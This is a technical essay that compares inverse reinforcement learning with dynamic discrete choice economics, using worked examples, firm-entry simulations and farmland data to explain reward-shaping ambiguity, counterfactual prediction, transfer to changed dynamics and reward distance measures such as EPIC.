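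Economics and reinforcement learning use the model for different purposes. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, where the goal is to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, where the goal is to act in it. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is a route-recommendation model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its developers reported that it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. An economist might use the same data to estimate how many drivers would avoid a new toll.

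### What choices leave undetermined

With A actions in each of X states, there are AX payoffs to find. The choice probabilities in a state sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only A − 1 independent numbers per state, or (A − 1)X in all. That leaves X payoffs undetermined, one for each state. With two actions and 100 mileage brackets, for example, Zurcher's problem would have 200 unknown payoffs and 100 equations.

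Shaping also has one free number per state, the potential. According to Kang, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002, three years after Ng and colleagues' paper, that shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice.

In the bus problem, if mileage after a replacement builds up as it would on any new engine, shaping adds Φ(x) − Φ(0) to the cost of replacing an engine that has run x miles, and changes the running costs to compensate. If Zurcher's decisions fit a replacement cost of 8,000 dollars at every mileage, they fit equally well a combination of different running costs and a replacement cost that rises to 10,000 dollars at 200,000 miles, perhaps because a worn engine has less scrap value.

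Rust resolved this by assuming that the replacement cost is the same at every mileage and that a new engine has no running costs. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, note that the cost could in principle vary with mileage, because mileage might affect the labour needed for rebuilding or the resale value of the old engine.

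### Setting one action's payoff to zero

The most common way to pick one member of the class is to choose an anchor action in each state and set its payoff to zero. The other payoffs then follow from the choice probabilities. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s. By the formula for p(a), an action's value is V(s) + log p(a | s). The anchor has no payoff of its own, so its value is only the discounted value of what follows, which gives

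V(s) = −log p(anchor | s) + γE[V(s′) | s, anchor]

The economist can estimate everything in this equation except V, and the equation has exactly one solution. The remaining payoffs are

R(s, a) = V(s) + log p(a | s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a]

Suppose the anchors in the short and long example are the short route and the last step of the long one. Then V(s₁) = 0 and V(s₀) = −log 0.354 = 1.04, so the first step of the long route has a payoff of 1.04 + log 0.646 = 0.6. Payoffs of 0, 0.6 and 0 produce the same behaviour as the true payoffs of 3, 0 and 4.

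Economists disagree about how much this step assumes. Kang calls it a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it fixes the location of the reward without limiting which preferences the model can represent. Kalouptsidi and colleagues are warier, because researchers who study firms often set the scrap value of a closed business to zero, usually without data to justify it. In shipping, where data exist, Kalouptsidi found in an earlier study that scrap values vary dramatically with market conditions.

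We can test the anchor by changing the payoff of the last step, taken from s₁. In the table, "shaped" again means shaped with Φ(s₁) = 5.

| Payoffs | Short | Long | Last step | Chance of long now | After adding 1 to the last step | After doubling the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 | 4 | 65% | 82% | 99% |
| Shaped | 3 | 4.5 | −1 | 65% | 82% | 43% |
| Anchored | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 65% | 82% | 65% |

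Adding 1 to the last payoff raises the return of long to 4.5 under both the true and the shaped payoffs. Doubling the last payoff raises the return to 7.2 under the true payoffs but lowers it to 2.7 under the shaped ones, where that payoff is negative. Doubling has no effect under the anchored payoffs, where the last payoff is zero. The anchor is therefore a free normalisation, in Lewbel's sense, for predicting the response to an added amount, but predicting the response to doubling makes it an assumption about the world, which is false in this example.

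An economist who can measure the payoff of one action can use that value instead of setting it to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that separate data on the average payoff of some reference policy in each state would also identify one reward function in the class. Any error in the measurement then carries over to the result.

### Which changes have a predictable effect

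For two actions, a short calculation shows which changes are safe. Let R₁ and R₂ be columns listing the payoffs of actions 1 and 2 in each state. Let P₁ and P₂ be the corresponding transition matrices, with one row for each current state, and let I be the identity matrix. Shaping replaces R₁ with R₁ − (I − γP₁)Φ and R₂ with R₂ − (I − γP₂)Φ.

Now suppose a government changes the payoffs to H₁R₁ + g₁ and H₂R₂ + g₂. The columns g₁ and g₂ contain known amounts, and the matrices H₁ and H₂ contain multipliers. The dynamics stay the same. Two candidates that used to differ by shaping with potential Φ now differ by H₁(I − γP₁)Φ for action 1 and H₂(I − γP₂)Φ for action 2. They still predict the same behaviour exactly when these differences are also a case of shaping, with some potential Ψ:

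H₁(I − γP₁)Φ = (I − γP₁)Ψ

H₂(I − γP₂)Φ = (I − γP₂)Ψ

Solving the lower equation for Ψ, substituting into the upper one and requiring the result to hold for every Φ gives

H₁M = MH₂, where M = (I − γP₁)(I − γP₂)⁻¹

Kalouptsidi and colleagues derive this condition differently, as a special case of a theorem that covers any number of actions and almost any change to the payoffs. M depends only on the dynamics and the discount factor, so an economist can check the condition before estimating any payoffs.

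The condition does not involve the known amounts g₁ and g₂. If the government only adds known amounts, H₁ and H₂ are both the identity matrix and the condition always holds. Economists had already proved this case, which covers a tuition subsidy, a payment for scrapping a car that depends on its age, and a bonus for teachers that depends on how many classes they attend. But the amounts must be in the same units as the payoffs. Economists can infer payoffs from choices only relative to the size of the shocks, so to predict the effect of a 1,000-dollar subsidy, they also need to know how many dollars one unit of payoff is worth. Rust could use Zurcher's replacement costs for this.

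Percentage changes are much harder. Suppose the government multiplies the payoff of action 1 in state s by λ₁(s) and that of action 2 by λ₂(s). The condition becomes

λ₁(s)M(s, s′) = M(s, s′)λ₂(s′)

for every pair of states. The diagonal entries of M are always positive, so λ₁(s) must equal λ₂(s), which means that the government must change both actions' payoffs by the same percentage in each state. Wherever M(s, s′) is not zero, the percentage must also be the same in s and s′. A subsidy that covers 10 per cent of the cost of one action fails at once. In the bus problem, a 10 per cent rise in the cost of replacing a worn engine is 800 dollars if the cost is 8,000 and 1,000 dollars if it is 10,000, and Zurcher's decisions don't reveal which is right.

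Even in a one-off choice, where M is the identity matrix, the percentage must be the same for both actions, though it may vary between states. This is because choices reveal only differences between payoffs, and doubling one payoff changes the difference by an amount that depends on that payoff's level. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that when choices affect the future, only three kinds of change to payoffs have a predictable effect whatever the dynamics: adding known amounts, multiplying every payoff by one common factor, and adding one common amount to every payoff.

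We can predict the response to removing an option if the removal does not change the states or the dynamics of the other options. The candidates' remaining payoffs still differ only by shaping, so every candidate predicts the same response. Suppose the agent at s₁ has an extra option, which is to finish with a payoff of 3 instead of 4. Removing it makes s₁ less valuable, and the chance of taking the long route falls from 71 to 65 per cent. Shaping turns the payoffs of 3 and 4 into −2 and −1, which predict the same fall. Researchers have simulated such removals to study what would happen without social security, or if patients could not see a doctor in the first days of an illness. Sometimes removing an option also removes states, as when the state records the previous action. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the response is still predictable in a common type of model, where everything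 else in the state evolves independently of what people choose.

Predicting the response to an added option is less safe, because past choices contain no direct evidence about it. The response is predictable if the new option is a suitable mixture of old ones. For example, its payoff and its probability of leading to each next state could both be halfway between those of keeping and replacing an engine. Economists also ask how one group would behave with another group's payoffs. Copying the payoffs of every action makes the response predictable if the two groups face the same dynamics. Copying the payoff of a single action never does, because each group's payoffs have their own unknown potential.

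An economist can predict how investors would respond to a tax of a known amount per trade without knowing their true payoffs. The logarithms of the investors' choice probabilities belong to the class of compatible rewards, so the economist can subtract the tax from them, solve the model again and get the response that the true payoffs would give. The calculation also requires the dynamics, the discount factor and the assumption of soft-optimal choice, so the choice frequencies alone are not enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a common argument for inferring preferences, that assessing a tax on financial transactions requires knowing investors' preferences as well as their policy. That argument is too strong for a tax of a known amount per trade.

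### Whether people are better off

A government may also want to know how much its policy helps or harms people, which correct predictions of behaviour may not reveal. Shaping lowers the value of each state by the state's potential. If two candidates differ by Φ before a policy and by Ψ after it, their estimates of the gain in state s differ by Φ(s) − Ψ(s). They imply the same behaviour whenever some Ψ exists, but the same gain only if Ψ equals Φ.

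Adding known amounts does not change the potential, so the gain is the same for every candidate. Doubling every payoff also doubles the potential, so the gain can differ between candidates. In the example with the short and long routes, doubling raises the chance of taking the long route from 65 to 77 per cent under both the true and the anchored payoffs. But the return of the long route rises from 3.6 to 7.2 under the true payoffs and only from 0.6 to 1.2 under the anchored ones.

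Even when all candidate payoffs agree, whether a change counts as a gain depends on whether we treat the shocks as real benefits. Suppose a regulator bans the short route. If we count the shocks as real benefits, as Kalouptsidi and colleagues do, the value of the starting state falls by 0.44, from 4.04 to 3.6. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* instead measures value by the average return, which rises by 0.21, from 3.39 to 3.6. The ban hurts people who had good reasons for taking the short route and helps people who took it by mistake. All the payoffs in the class give both figures, so removing the shaping ambiguity wouldn't tell us which figure to use.

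### A firm that enters and leaves a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues built a simulation to see how large the errors can be. In each period, a firm decides whether to be active in a market where demand can be high, medium or low. Entering costs 9, staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period, and a firm that leaves receives a scrap value of 10. The discount factor is 0.95. An economist knows the firm's choice probabilities, the dynamics of demand and the profits before fixed costs, but not the entry cost, the fixed cost or the scrap value. Economists usually deal with this by setting either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

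The table shows what the economist would estimate in each case. The lower rows give the chance that an inactive firm enters when demand is low, and the effect of a subsidy on such a firm's value.

| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Cost of entry | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
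| Chance of entry, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Change in the firm's value, subsidy of 0.9 | 5.54 | 5.54 | 5.54 |
| Change in the firm's value, subsidy of 10% | 5.54 | −0.30 | 89.76 |

Both estimated models are shaped versions of the true one. One comes from giving a potential of 10 to the state of having been active in the last period, and 0 to every other state. This lowers the scrap value from 10 to 0 and changes the payoff from entering to −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5. Giving the same state a potential of −110 produces the other model, shown in the last column. The potential is this large because a fixed cost of 5.5 in every future period has a present value of 5.5/0.05 = 110, so removing that cost without changing the firm's behaviour requires adding 110 to the scrap value.

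In the true model, 10 per cent of the entry cost is 0.9, so the two subsidies are the same policy. With the scrap value set to zero, the firm appears to earn 0.5 by entering, and the 10 per cent subsidy reduces that gain by a tenth, so the economist would predict slightly fewer entries and a poorer firm. With the fixed cost set to zero, the 10 per cent subsidy appears to be worth 11.35 for each entry, so the economist would predict that the firm keeps leaving the market to enter again. When demand is medium, the true chance that an active firm stays falls from 81 to 70 per cent, but this model predicts a fall to 0.4 per cent.

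The simulation also includes a more profitable market, where entry costs 6. Replacing the firm's entry cost with that market's should lower it by 3. The reduction appears to be 1.1 if the economist sets the scrap value to zero in both markets, and 50.5 if the economist sets the fixed cost to zero in both. Using the same convention in two markets doesn't make their payoffs comparable, because it implies a different potential in each.

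### Farmland in the United States

The same problem affects estimates from real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied American landowners who decide each year whether to plant crops, using land-use records from 2010 to 2013 for 515 counties and from 2008 for 132 counties. The payoff from each choice depends on measured crop returns and on an unknown cost or benefit that varies with how long the field has been out of crops. Owners replant about 85 per cent of fields that had crops the year before, 27 to 43 per cent of fields after one year without crops, depending on the year, and 1.6 per cent after two years.

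An earlier model by Scott set the unknown part of the payoff from not planting to zero for all fields. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared this with a model that uses farmland sale prices. If the price of a field equals the value of owning it, researchers can infer the unknown part from prices, though not from planting decisions, because shaping changes the value of each state without changing the decisions. Under this assumption, which suits a market with many similar owners, a statistical test rejected Scott's zeros.

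| Average across fields | Payoff from not planting set to 0 | Land prices used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Planting after a year with crops, dollars per acre | −722 | −1,229 |
| Planting after one year without crops, dollars per acre | −2,584 | −1,119 |
| Not planting after a year with crops, dollars per acre | 0 | −2,380 |
| Long-run elasticity of cropland | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Change in cropland after a fertiliser tax | 0.32 | −0.16 |

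The long-run elasticity measures how much cropland responds to a lasting change in crop returns. Both models give an elasticity of 0.57, so a 10 per cent rise in returns eventually increases cropland by between 5 and 6 per cent. The models agree on the effect of this percentage change because the researchers measured crop returns directly, which makes 10 per cent of returns a known amount, unlike 10 per cent of an entry cost inferred from behaviour.

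Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover nutrients, so the owner needs less fertiliser afterwards. The researchers had no data on this saving, so they took it to be the difference in planting costs between a field that had crops last year and one that did not. They simulated a fertiliser tax that raises the cost of replanting by a tenth of the saving. In the land-price model, a fallow year saves about 110 dollars per acre on average, so the tax discourages replanting and cropland falls. In the model with zeros, planting after a fallow year appears to cost 1,862 dollars more than replanting, because the model can explain so few owners returning to crops only if that cost is high. The saving is then negative, so the tax acts as a subsidy and cropland rises.

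The size of these effects is unclear. The first figure is a 32 per cent increase in the article's text, but a note beside the results gives 0.32 and −0.16 as percentage changes, which would make the increase only 0.32 per cent. The land-price estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the payoff from planting runs from −2,700 to −804 dollars after a year with crops, and from −4,020 to −284 dollars after a year without, so the true saving could be far from 110 dollars. Still, the disagreement about the sign shows that the zeros can determine the forecast for a tax, even though they don't affect the elasticity.

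### Reporting a range instead

An economist who doesn't trust any normalisation can report every prediction the data allow. In the short and long example, doubling the last payoff z makes the long route better than the short one by 0.6 + 0.9z. Behaviour alone places no limit on z. If the economist assumes that z lies between 0 and 5, the advantage is between 0.6 and 5.1, and the chance of taking the long route after the change is between 65 and 99 per cent, which is a wide range but rules out a fall in that chance.

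For the simulated firm, the economist could similarly assume only that the entry cost and the fixed cost are not negative. The entry cost is then between 0 and 113.5, so a 10 per cent subsidy is worth between 0 and 11.35 for each entry. These assumptions rule out the model with no scrap value, in which the subsidy acted as a tax, but not the model with no fixed cost and its absurd turnover. To rule out that model too, the economist would need some evidence about fixed costs or scrap values, though not an exact figure.

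In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues turn this approach into a general method. They derive the narrowest bounds that the data and chosen assumptions justify on payoffs, on behaviour after a policy change and on outcomes such as the policy's average effect on welfare. When the outcome is a single number, the possible values form an interval, and a computer can find each end by solving a constrained optimisation problem. The method also allows for sampling error, which widens the interval in a finite dataset. They apply it to a simulated firm entering and leaving a market and to the export decisions of Colombian manufacturing plants. In both cases, the bounds narrow as the economist adds assumptions.

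## Using a learned reward in a changed environment

A subsidy changes payoffs but not the dynamics, whereas other changes often affect the dynamics. An engineer learns a reward in a simulator and then uses it on a real robot whose wheels slip more often, or a government extends unemployment benefits from six months to twelve. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do in new circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take this critique as a reason to recover the reward itself, because anyone who knows the true reward can combine it with the new dynamics and solve for the new behaviour. But rewards that predict the same behaviour in the old environment may predict different behaviour in the new one.

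### Shaping before and after averaging

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics if the shaped reward is a function of the state, the action and the next state, and the discount factor stays the same. Shaping then lowers the return of every history from the same start by the same amount, and new dynamics change only how likely each history is.

But many learning methods produce a reward that depends only on the state and the action. Shaping then adds γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), where the average over next states uses the original environment's transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the added term doesn't change with them, so it is no longer a shaping term.

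The agent's short route gives a reward of 3, and its long route gives 0 and then 4 from s₁. Shaping with Φ(s₁) = 5 turned the long route's rewards into 4.5 and −1. Suppose the true reward for choosing the long route is 0 whichever state it leads to. The table gives the long route's return in four environments. The short route's return is 3 in all four.

| Environment | True reward | Shaped reward that depends on the next state | Shaped reward averaged under the old dynamics |
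|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Long ends the episode at once | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Long reaches s₁ half of the time and otherwise ends | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.05 |
| Original dynamics, discount factor cut to 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

When long ends immediately, it is worth nothing and the agent should take short. The averaged reward still gives 4.5 for long, so the agent takes long. The 4.5 came from adding the potential of s₁, which the last step used to subtract. The agent now never reaches s₁, so that subtraction never happens. A reward that depends on the next state adds the potential only when the agent arrives at s₁, so the agent correctly takes short.

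The engineer cannot simply decide to use the safe version. In the original environment, long never led straight to the end, so the engineer cannot infer the correct reward for that step from behaviour there. Working it out would require knowing how much of the 4.5 was potential, which the data do not determine.

In general, the averaged reward for a state and action is wrong by γ times the difference between the old and new average potential of the next state. So if the potentials span a range of width W and the transition probabilities shift by at most ε in total, each step's reward is off by at most γWε and a policy's return by at most γWε/(1 − γ). With W = 5, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the return could be wrong by as much as 2.25, far more than the 0.6 difference between the two routes. In this example long is used only once, so the actual error is 0.225. The bound is of little use to an engineer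 who has no idea how large the potentials are.

One compatible reward is the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities. For a soft-optimal agent with this reward, the value of every state is log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0 under any dynamics and any discount factor. The agent therefore repeats the demonstrator's old choice frequencies in any environment. It would take long 65 per cent of the time even when long ends at once, whereas a soft-optimal agent with the true reward would do so about 5 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as myopic, which amounts to assuming that all states have the same value.

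### A different discount factor

The last row of the table is a separate problem, because there even the reward that depends on the next state fails. Shaping built for a discount factor γ leaves a remainder when an agent discounts at some other rate δ. Over a history s₀, s₁, s₂, … that ends in a state with zero potential, it adds

−Φ(s₀) + (γ − δ)[Φ(s₁) + δΦ(s₂) + δ²Φ(s₃) + …]

to the return. The bracket depends on the route. Here the remainder for long is 0.4 × 5 = 2, which raises its return from 2 to 4 and reverses the choice.

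Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite a study that simulated how the market for LCD televisions would change if buyers gave no weight to the future. Such a prediction depends on how the analyst has divided the value of waiting between present and later payoffs, and the buyers' original behaviour does not determine that division.

### When the reward depends on the next state

Letting the reward depend on the next state solved the problem in the second and third rows, but it introduces another ambiguity, S′-redistribution. The commuter's train was on time on half the days, and the commuter's behaviour revealed only that the ride was worth 12 on average. If a punctual ride is worth x and a late one y, we know only that x + y = 24.

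Now the railway improves and 60 per cent of trains are on time. The average is 0.6x + 0.4(24 − x) = 9.6 + 0.2x, which can be any number. Three pairs of values that all fit the old behaviour give different averages. If x = y = 12, the average is still 12. If x = 20 and y = 4, it is 13.6. If x = −548 and y = 572, it is −100, so the commuter should walk.

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. For any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any function L that assigns a number to each state and action, there is an S′-redistribution of the true reward under the old dynamics whose average under the new dynamics is exactly L(s, a) for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. The proof needs only two equations for each such pair. The rewards for the possible next states must have the same average as the true reward under the old probabilities, and an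 average of L(s, a) under the new ones. These equations always have a solution, because two different probability distributions both sum to 1 and so can't be proportional.

If the probabilities have changed everywhere, any policy could therefore be optimal under a learned reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly. This is true however small the change is, and for every data source that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, including optimal and soft-optimal demonstrations and anything else that can be computed from action values. Comparing a punctual ride with a late one would reveal the difference between x and y, but no comparison of rides that were possible in the old environment gives any information about the reward for a ride that was impossible there.

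The theorem proves that a bad reward exists in the class, but I would not read it as a forecast of what learning programs do. The bad reward may be bizarre, like −548 for a punctual train. Suppose instead that both kinds of ride are worth between 0 and 24. The new average then lies between 9.6 and 14.4, and the train route is worth between 3.8 and 6.2, against 4 for walking. This assumption nearly settles the choice in favour of the train, but the train route could still be worth slightly less than walking.

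If we make the stronger assumption that the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, but this requires that the commuter not care whether the train is late. The assumption also does not solve the shaping problem, since the averaged reward that overvalued long had this form.

### The same result in economics

Economists reached a similar conclusion. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, contrast two reforms of unemployment insurance. Raising the weekly payment adds a known amount to payoffs, so job seekers' response can be predicted. Their response to a longer period of entitlement generally can't be predicted, because that reform changes the transition probabilities.

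The condition for an exception resembles the one for changes in payoffs. With two actions, the matrix M that determined which payoff changes were safe must be the same before and after the dynamics change. Otherwise, some shapings of the payoffs under the old dynamics are no longer shapings under the new ones. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that the same condition applies when only the discount factor changes. The condition holds trivially when people's choices have no effect on later states, because M is then the identity matrix both times, but it fails in most dynamic problems of interest.

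*Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) uses the example of a hotel chain. The chain buys land and a building when it enters a town, pays property tax while it operates there, and sells the property when it leaves. An economist wants to know how the chain would respond if land prices followed a different course. The economist can't work this out from the chain's entry and exit choices, because they don't separate the entry cost from the discounted resale value.

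When the economist set the scrap value to zero for the firm simulated in the previous section, entering appeared to pay 0.5, which is really −9 + 0.95 × 10. Suppose the scrap value comes from selling land, and land prices are now likely to fall, so that a firm entering today expects to get back only 5. Entry and resale together are then worth −9 + 0.95 × 5 = −4.25. The economist's model still values entry at 0.5 because it treats an expectation about land prices as a fixed part of the payoff from entering. In Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's numerical examples, errors of this kind are large enough to reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

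Yet economists often simulate changed dynamics, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that many of these simulations are sound if the model behind them is right. The models divide the state into a part k that people's choices affect, such as whether a firm is already in the market, and a part w that evolves by itself, such as demand. The payoff has the form

θ₀(a, k) + Z(a, w)θ₁(a, k)

where Z is something the researcher can measure, such as revenue. If w varies enough, choices determine θ₁, and the remaining ambiguity is in θ₀. The only potentials that keep the payoff in this form depend on k alone, so the shaping terms never involve the dynamics of w. A researcher can therefore change those dynamics, for instance by making demand more volatile, and every candidate will predict the same response. Changing the dynamics of k is as unsafe as before.

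This covers studies of volatile demand for ready-mixed concrete and of shoppers' responses to lasting price changes. It doesn't cover the hotel without further assumptions, because Z has to differ between the two actions, and land prices affect both the cost of entering and the proceeds of leaving. The prediction also depends on the formula being correct. If fixed costs vary with demand, the prediction may be wrong, and past choices may not reveal the error.

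### Rewards that depend only on the state

In machine learning, the best-known remedy also restricts the form of the reward. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine presented it in 2018 as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The method trains two programs in alternation. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from a learner's, and the learner adjusts its policy π to produce steps that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. The classifier assigns each step a probability of coming from the demonstrator,

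D = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

If training works as hoped, g ends up as the reward and h as the potential, so an engineer can discard h and use g in a new environment. Fu and colleagues tried this in a maze whose wall they moved after training, and on a simulated four-legged robot after disabling two of its legs. In both cases, a reward that depended only on the state transferred much better than one that could also depend on the action. On the robot, the state-only reward still did much worse than the true reward.

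Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than guess, so D is ½ everywhere and f equals log π(a | s) for the demonstrator's policy. Economists estimate these same log-probabilities directly. The adversarial training adds no information about the reward, and anything further about the reward comes from the assumption that f splits into g and h in only one way.

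The split is unique, up to a constant, under four conditions:

- The true reward and g depend only on the state.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- The states are sufficiently connected, in a sense explained below.
- Training has reached its exact solution.

To see why, suppose that g + d and h + e fit as well as g and h. Then d(s) − e(s) + γe(s′) = 0 for every possible step from s to s′. If two actions in the same state lead to x and y, which we can call linked states, then e(x) = e(y). If chains of such links join all the states, and every state can follow some other, then e is a constant c and d is the constant (1 − γ)c.

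Each condition is necessary. If g can depend on the action, a change in g can offset any change in h, so the whole shaping ambiguity returns. If training stops early, f reflects how far the contest between the two programs has progressed and may not equal the demonstrator's log-probabilities.

Connection fails when, for example, a security guard always alternates between day and night shifts. Cao and colleagues show that we can add any amount c to the reward of every day state and subtract c/γ from that of every night state without affecting the guard's choices, because the following night's deduction cancels each day's bonus. We therefore cannot tell from the guard's record whether days are better than nights. This matters once a new rota allows two day shifts in a row.

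Random transitions are a problem because h(s′) depends on the next state, while log π(a | s) does not. One repair replaces h(s′) with its average, but Kang shows that this isn't enough to identify the reward. Suppose one action leads to x or y with equal probability and another leads to z. Adding 0, 2 and 1 to the potentials of x, y and z raises both averages by 1, so the change can't be detected from the agent's choice between the two actions. It could be detected if a third action led to x for certain. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward is identifiable in a random environment if the states are connected and each state has as many sufficiently different actions as it has possible successors. They also criticize Fu and colleagues for not stating precisely what role the choice of actions plays in their conditions. The choice matters because, with only one action available, watching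 the agent would reveal nothing about the reward even if every state were connected to every other.

The assumption that reward depends only on the state can be false. In the example with two routes, the true reward in the first state depends on the action. A state-only reward still fits the behaviour if it gives s₁ a reward of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. When long ends at once, this reward makes the two routes equally good, so the agent takes long half of the time instead of 5 per cent of the time. In larger problems the data can sometimes refute the assumption, because a single list of state values must explain the choices among all actions in all states, and there are usually many more choices than states.

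### Watching the same reward in two environments

A different remedy collects more data. Shaping mixes the payoff of an action with the value of what follows, and a change of environment alters the second without altering the first. Suppose we can also observe an agent with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. Writing x, y and z for the rewards of short, long and the last step, the choice frequencies of the two agents give

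y + 0.9z − x = 0.6
y + 0.5z − x = −1

Subtracting leaves 0.4z = 1.6, so z = 4 and y − x = −3. This rules out the shaped values of 4.5 and −1. We still don't know x and y separately, because nothing leads back to the first state and its potential remains free.

Cao and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for processes that never end. If two rewards each fit both agents, their difference must be a shaping term in each environment, with some potential w in one and v in the other. The reward is identified up to a constant if the two shaping terms can be equal for all states and actions only when at least one potential is constant.

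We can check this for a world with two rooms, in which an agent can stay or move. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the conditions are

- staying in room 1: 0.1w₁ = 0.5v₁
- staying in room 2: 0.1w₂ = 0.5v₂
- moving from room 1: w₁ − 0.9w₂ = v₁ − 0.5v₂
- moving from room 2: w₂ − 0.9w₁ = v₂ − 0.5v₁

The first two equations give v₁ = 0.2w₁ and v₂ = 0.2w₂. Substituting these into either of the others gives 0.8w₁ = 0.8w₂, so both potentials are constant. The four equations have rank 3, one less than the number of unknowns, and the remaining degree of freedom is the constant that cannot be determined from behaviour. Without the option of moving, only the first two equations would remain, and any w₁ and w₂ would satisfy them. Different discount factors are therefore not always enough, because the actions must also lead to sufficiently different places.

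Changing the dynamics has the same effect. If the discount factor is 0.9 in both environments but attempts to move fail half the time in the second, the equations for staying give v₁ = w₁ and v₂ = w₂, and the equations for moving then require w₁ = w₂, as before.

Even when a reward can be identified in principle, estimates of it from real data may be too inaccurate to be useful. Suppose the second agent in the example with two routes had a discount factor of 0.89. The last reward would then be the difference between two estimates divided by 0.01. If each estimate could be off by 0.05, the answer for z could be off by 10, compared with 0.25 when the second discount factor is 0.5. Cao and colleagues warn that in practice the system of equations often needs to be well-conditioned, meaning that it does not magnify errors in this way.

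The method also assumes that the two agents want the same things. Norets and Tang propose it for groups of people who face different transition probabilities, such as workers whose incomes evolve differently as they approach retirement. If the groups also value leisure differently, we would wrongly attribute that difference to their different expected futures. Observing one person in two environments is safer when possible.

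A deadline can provide the variation with only one agent. If the reward is the same at every step and the process stops at a known time, the agent weighs the future differently as the end approaches, so its early and late choices give different equations for the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the agent could be in any state just before the end and its possible plans differ enough in how long they keep it in each state.

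For many purposes, we don't need to identify the reward fully. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines when data from several demonstrators are enough to train an optimal agent in a new environment, even if some ambiguity about the reward remains. With the two discount factors, we could not determine x or y, but we learned that y − x = −3, which is enough to choose short when long ends immediately.

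### Assuming that the reward is simple

When a second environment isn't available, a researcher can choose the simplest reward that fits the behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do this for rewards that vary over time, which are even more ambiguous because each time step has its own potentials. They count a reward as simple if it rarely changes or if it is a shifting mixture of a few fixed features. For rewards that rarely change, they give an efficient algorithm guaranteed to find the smallest number of changes consistent with the behaviour. For mixtures, they solve an approximate version of the problem.

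Their test environment is a grid of 25 squares in which an agent divides its time between home and water. The appeal of each drifts over 50 steps. They learned a mixture reward on the open grid, then used it on one grid with added barriers and another with "sticky" squares, where any action fails to move the agent 80 per cent of the time. The table shows how well each resulting policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. Scores are log-likelihoods, so closer to zero is better.

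| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the simple mixture reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Optimal for a reward from an earlier time-varying method | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Optimal for a reward that is constant over time | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, copied without change | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The mixture reward comes very close to the true one. I find the last row more striking. On the grid with barriers, copying the old behaviour beats both of the other learned rewards, so a poorly chosen reward can transfer worse than no reward.

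The result favours the method, but the researchers made its assumption true by building the true reward from two features, and they gave the method the demonstrator's exact policy. In a separate experiment on rewards with five switches, their algorithm needed 8 million demonstrations to find all five every time. With 200,000 it found about one, which shows that a preference for simplicity leads to too simple a reward when there is little data.

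### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers who test these methods need to measure how close a learned reward is to the true one. Two kinds of distance do this by first converting each reward to a standard form. Subtracting the unconverted rewards would be no use, because shaping can make harmless differences between them arbitrarily large.

Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison. It replaces a reward R with

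C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are independent random draws, with S and S′ from the same distribution over states. If we shape R with a potential Φ whose average is m, the four terms change by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then γ²m − γΦ(s′), then Φ(s) − γm, then γm − γ²m.

These sum to zero, so C is the same for every shaped version of R. EPIC takes the correlation ρ between the standard forms of two rewards, across a chosen distribution of steps, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

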